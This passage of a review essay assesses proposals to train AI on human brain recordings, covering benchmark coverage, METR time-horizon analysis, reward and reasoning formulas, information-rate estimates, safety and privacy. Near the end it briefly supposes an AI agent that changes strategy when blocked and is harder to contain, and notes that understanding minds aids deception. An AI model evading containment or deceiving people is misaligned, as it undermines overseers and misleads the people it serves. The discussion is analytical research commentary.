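Mineault and colleagues propose collecting three kinds of data. The first is estimates of latent variables, such as how confident each person was. Psychologists would infer these by fitting a model to a very large set of choices, and developers would then train AI on the estimates. Mineault and colleagues accept that the method works only if the psychologists' candidate models include the right kind of process. An AI model trained on the standard analysis of the two-step task, for example, could learn to mistake some planning for habit.

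The second kind is process-tracing data, such as speech and gaze. The third is paired recordings of brain activity and behaviour from people doing tasks that depend heavily on the six abilities.

Mineault and colleagues first aim to collect about 500 hours of recordings. Scientists have widely reused neuroscience datasets of roughly that size, but that doesn't show that 500 hours would improve an AI model. The researchers say nobody knows how much brain data such training needs, and would use the first 500 hours to decide whether to collect far more. Meta trained TRIBE v2 on a similar amount, mostly from people watching films or listening to podcasts. Mineault and colleagues would rather record people playing demanding games, such as chess or the negotiation game Diplomacy.

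### What AI tests and brain datasets cover

The researchers used a three-tier classification by Liu and colleagues to find out how well existing data cover these abilities. The first tier contains abilities AI has largely mastered, such as recognising faces. The second contains those in which AI has made partial progress, such as planning. The third contains those AI research has rarely explored, such as empathy and cognitive flexibility.

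They collected 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, from the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had GPT-5.2 list the abilities that each benchmark tests, then gave the benchmark the highest tier among those abilities. Almost all the benchmarks were in the second tier. Two were in the third: ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles whose rules the solver has to discover, and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model works with customers who need support.

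They also classified 21 large brain-imaging datasets, mostly by hand, but used Claude Opus 4.5 to label the two that had more than 50 tasks each. These datasets focused on vision and language, which AI already handles well. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort about 12,000 neuroscience and psychology preprints from 2025. Many of these studied abilities from the upper two tiers, but usually in small, short experiments.

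The benchmark result is partly circular. If a tier consists of abilities that AI research has rarely explored, few AI benchmarks will test them. The researchers had GPT-5.2 do the labelling 50 times, which shows how consistent the labels were but not whether they were right. The third tier also doesn't list abductive reasoning, so the survey provides little evidence about how well benchmarks cover it.

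The result for brain data is more useful and avoids the circularity problem. It suggests that anyone who wants to use brain recordings to teach AI flexibility or social reasoning would have to collect new recordings.

### Success on short and long tasks

Mineault and colleagues also compare how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They use figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it is expected to succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

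The researchers divide the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task, the ratio would be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

They find a ratio of about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 onwards, and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. For example, suppose that a system with constant risk, a recent model and a group of people all complete 80% of one-hour tasks. The type of curve that the researchers use then gives these success rates:

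| Length of task | Constant risk | Recent model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 25 hours | 0.4% | 12% | 50% |

Mineault and colleagues think people cope better than models with long tasks because people notice their mistakes and recover from them. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely changed. They conclude that models now make fewer mistakes at each step but still don't handle long tasks as well as people do.

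This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human ratio comes from two success rates in METR's data, about 50% on 90-minute tasks and about 20% on 16-hour tasks. Mythos completed half of the 16-hour tasks, far more than the people did. The table doesn't show this because it starts everyone at the same success rate. If the researchers' curves hold for longer tasks, people would overtake Mythos only at around 200 hours, far beyond the range of the data.

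The human curve also implies that people reach an 80% success rate only on tasks shorter than about 4 minutes. So a low ratio can come from failures on short tasks as much as from persistence on long ones.

Success rates can also fall more slowly without anyone recovering from a mistake. Suppose half of a group never fails, and everyone in the other half has a 50% chance of failing in each hour. The group's success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and 56% on three-hour tasks. The decline slows because most of the people who are likely to fail have already done so. Differences between tasks can have the same effect. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The ratio alone therefore can't show that models lack metacognition.

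### Using brain signals to guide rewards and reasoning

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes two ways of using a limited amount of brain data. The paper presents both methods as theory and reports no experiments. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a Swiss company.

The first method, reinforcement learning from human brain, extends a common way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Donoso would also record the raters' brains and add a signal from regions involved in judging value. Training would maximise the average of

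r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the request, y is the answer, r is the predicted rating and B is the brain signal. The weights α and β set how much the brain signal and the last term count. The last term stops the model from drifting too far from its earlier version by comparing its current probability of giving the answer, π, with the earlier probability, π₀.

Suppose two answers have predicted ratings of 0.8 and 0.7, and brain signals of 0.2 and 0.6. If α is 0.5 and we ignore the last term, their totals are 0.9 and 1.0, so adding the brain signal changes the preferred answer from the first to the second.

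Donoso's second method is chain of thought from human brain. It applies to a single step z in solving problem x, after the reasoning so far, h:

r(x, h, z) − β log [π(z | x, h) / π₀(z | x, h)] − γ B(x, h, z)

This time B comes from brain regions involved in controlling thought. A high value is a sign that the step is unreliable, so the formula subtracts B. If every possible next step has a high B, the model could go back and try another route. In both methods, a program trained to predict brain signals would estimate B for new text, so the finished model would not need anyone in a scanner.

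Both methods depend on turning brain activity into one meaningful number, which is difficult. Donoso wants to use the ventral striatum as a source of reward signals and cites the two-step study by Daw and colleagues. But Feher da Silva, Hare and colleagues later questioned what such studies had found in that region. Activity in a region can also have several causes. A rater's brain might respond to an answer because the answer is true, well written or flattering.

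Donoso sees an advantage in some of these responses being automatic, because that makes them more immediate and objective than ratings. But a careful rater might overrule an immediate reaction. Someone might enjoy a flattering answer and still give it a low rating, and adding the brain signal would then weaken the better judgement.

Another limitation of the reasoning method is that hard problems can take hours or days to solve, longer than a scanning session. Donoso suggests recording people as they solve short problems and teaching models to break long problems into similar pieces, but acknowledges that what the models learn may not carry over.

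### What researchers have tried

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, had already proposed training AI on brain data as one of several ways neuroscience might make AI safer. They expect brain data to be most useful when behaviour gives a poor training signal. For example, people may find a moral judgement hard to label, or be unable to explain how they avoided a car accident. Sometimes the hidden state itself matters, such as whether someone means what they say.

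One proposal, still only an idea, is to have a language model generate "hidden brain tokens" before it writes. These would be predictions of brain activity during difficult thinking, which the model would use as a scratch pad.

Experiments so far have been much more modest than the proposals. Training on brain recordings has made some vision networks more robust and improved small speech models on several tasks. Mineault and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning on brain activity improved audio and video models on social tasks, which is closer to their six abilities. Donoso describes robots that learned from EEG signals of reward and error, a decision-making model guided by recordings from electrodes inside the brain, and a recent study that used EEG to fit a language model's outputs to people's preferences in image generation.

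The attempt most relevant to safety, fine-tuning language models on scans of people making moral decisions, did not work. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have had too little data. That is plausible, but the safety proposal still has no successful test on moral judgement. The social-task results also do not show that brain data can make a leading language model more flexible or better at judging its own limits.

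### Progress without brain data

Meanwhile, AI has improved quickly by other means. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) estimated the 50% time horizon of leading models at around 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

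METR's exact time horizons are uncertain, but the trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Some of this progress is in areas where Mineault and colleagues expected difficulty. They write that models struggle with the ARC-AGI puzzles, but Google reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

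Mathematics is a harder test of their view of abductive reasoning, because a new proof often needs an idea that nobody has written down. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in November 2026, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers would then take about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model was not just repeating the accepted view.

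These results count against the claim that AI needs brain data to make discoveries or solve unfamiliar puzzles, but they do not show that AI now performs equally well on all kinds of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

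Work inside companies shows a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A simpler explanation for this pattern than missing brain data is that reinforcement learning works well when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and less well when judging success is slow or difficult. Mineault and colleagues partly agree, since they think AI improves fastest where tests are good.

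The two explanations make different predictions about abilities that people can't fully explain but whose results are easy to check. Mathematical insight is one, because people rarely record how an idea came to them but a computer can check the proof. Recognising objects is another, because nobody can describe how their visual cortex does it but people can easily label the pictures. AI does well at both, which suggests that the lack of a reliable score matters more than the lack of a record of the thinking. Developers might therefore gain more from better ways of judging open-ended work than from brain scans.

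The argument about process is less affected, because proving a theorem is little evidence that a model reached the proof as a mathematician would. Mineault and colleagues want models whose failures people can understand, and a higher score does not guarantee that. They accept that ordinary AI research may remove the unevenness before neuroscience can help, but argue that the brain recordings would still be valuable for understanding the human mind.

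### How much information scans add

Brain scans carry very little information compared with the text that developers already have. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues collected estimates of how quickly different signals convey information:

| Signal | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Other behaviour | About 10 |
| Electrodes inside the brain | 7 to 13 |
| fMRI | 3 to 7 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.3 |

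(One EEG method reaches about 17 bits per second, but it relies on responses to flickering images, which are less relevant to training AI.)

At 7 bits per second, 500 hours of fMRI would provide about 12.6 million bits. At only 3 bits per token, GPT-6 Astra's 10 trillion or more tokens of text come to at least 30 trillion bits, more than two million times as much. The text would still provide about 85,000 times as many bits as the 14,000 hours planned at Stanford.

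Brain scanning compares even less well with speech when cost is included. In the Game of 24 study, people earned about $11 an hour for thinking aloud. At that rate, a dollar would buy roughly 12,600 bits of continuous speech, compared with about 50 bits from a scanner that costs $500 an hour.

These figures measure how much of a known message researchers can currently recover from the brain. A recording may contain other information, and even a small amount of the right kind can be very useful. For example, one bit would be enough to distinguish an adding machine that uses a table from one that carries digits. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think brain data could be worth collecting if behaviour can't reveal the information, or if brain recordings provide more of it per dollar. Because fMRI is expensive, they think electrodes or a newer ultrasound method are more likely to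 meet the second condition.

Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, approached the question mathematically. They asked how many extra labelled examples an ordinary model would need to match one that had also learned from brain data. They call the number of labels that each brain sample replaces the exchange rate, ρ:

error with n_B brain samples and n_T labels = error with n_T + ρn_B labels alone

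In their simplified model, both the brain's responses and the correct answers are weighted sums of the input plus noise. However many brain samples researchers collect, when labels are also plentiful the total value approaches a ceiling of

σ²(d − k)² / (d m²) labels

where d is the number of values in each input, k is the number of features that the recorded brain activity represents, and σ² is the noise in the labels. The mismatch m is the size of the part of the task that those features leave out. Their example uses pictures with 4,096 pixels, 410 brain features and a mismatch of 0.05. If we set the label noise to 1, the ceiling is about 1.3 million labels. A developer with 1.3 million labels would then need only half as many as without brain data, but one with 100 million would save only about 1%.

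The brain data help by showing which parts of the input to ignore. If neurons do not respond to some feature of a picture, that feature is probably irrelevant to many of the tasks that brains do, and the model can give it less weight. This is consistent with the finding that brain data have made vision networks more robust. In the theory, even brain data with no relevance to the task help slightly, because they make the model less likely to fit noise. With a mismatch of 1, the maximum in this example, they would still help as much as about 3,300 labels. This effect may partly explain why shuffled brain data made some vision networks more robust.

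Lewis and colleagues conclude that brain data are worth collecting only under narrow cost conditions, and then as a small addition to other data. In one of their examples, developers should collect no brain data once a brain sample costs 20 times as much as a label. If a person paid $15 an hour produces one label every two seconds, and a scanner produces brain samples at the same rate, scanning reaches that limit when it costs $300 an hour. They chose settings that favoured brain data, so the real limit may be lower.

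Real brains and language models are far more complicated than weighted sums, and the theory measures only how well a model does a task, not how human its process is. The theory still supports one part of the case for brain data, because the savings are greatest when labels are scarce. Mineault and colleagues want to use brain recordings for abilities that are hard to learn from ordinary data, and labels for those abilities may well be scarce too. But the mismatch also has to be small, and nobody knows how well a scan captures the brain activity behind an ability such as good social judgement.

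### Would human-like AI be safer?

People who rely on an AI system need to know when it is likely to fail. Mineault and colleagues argue that models with human-like processes would make mistakes that people could anticipate and correct. In the 2024 roadmap, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses the term "alien error" for mistakes that people couldn't anticipate, such as a network labelling a cow "camel" because the cow is standing on sand. Developers can fix each error they find, but they can't find them all. Zador imagines a self-driving car that has a better safety record than human drivers but occasionally swerves into a yard and hits a child, and argues that nobody would accept it.

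There is a little evidence that brain data can help with this. When Dapello and colleagues trained a vision network on brain recordings from monkeys, its mistakes became more like people's. But the network was doing object recognition, where human mistakes are mostly harmless.

In other areas, human mistakes are often dangerous. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easily manipulated, and that exceptional intelligence does not make someone ethical. They therefore propose copying only selected features of the brain, such as robust perception, cooperation and understanding other people's minds.

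One of the main attractions of fine-tuning on brain data is that developers don't need to understand how the brain works, but to leave out human faults, they would have to know which patterns of activity produce them. A model trained to match everything in a recording can't learn the cooperation without the prejudice. Developers could choose which tasks to record, but people bring their biases to cooperative games too. Copying even a desirable ability carries some risk, because understanding other minds also helps with deceiving people.

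The proposals could also make AI more capable. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. But the approach in the 2026 paper is meant to produce more general intelligence, and most of its six abilities would make an AI agent more effective whatever its goals were. An agent that learns continually and changes strategy when blocked is more useful, but also harder to contain if it is doing harm. Mineault and colleagues reply that better self-assessment, agency and learning are critical for safe and reliable AI. This is most convincing for self-assessment, since a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can stop and request help.

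### Privacy

People choose what to write or say but have much less control over what a brain recording reveals. Donoso calls brain data automatic and unfiltered, and warns that it could be used to predict a person's voluntary actions. Patterns of brain activity also differ enough between people to make anonymity difficult, and few people have suitable recordings.

Recording raters' brains would create a privacy problem at work. An employer that wanted only a better reward signal would also collect data on attention, stress and effort, and could use that data to judge workers. Donoso suggests that future AI products might read the same kinds of signal from their users through wearable devices and adjust their answers to match. Companies could then collect more brain data from these conversations.

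Donoso calls for stronger consent procedures, clear rules on who owns the data, and protection for freedom of thought. Training a general model may require only patterns shared across many people, so developers might not have to keep detailed profiles of individuals.

Consent is also difficult because nobody can tell participants in advance everything their data might reveal. Future discoveries could uncover new signals in old recordings, which Donoso regards as an advantage. But someone who agreed in 2026 to share brain scans taken during a chess game might later find that the scans show signs of an illness or an attitude they had never told anyone about.
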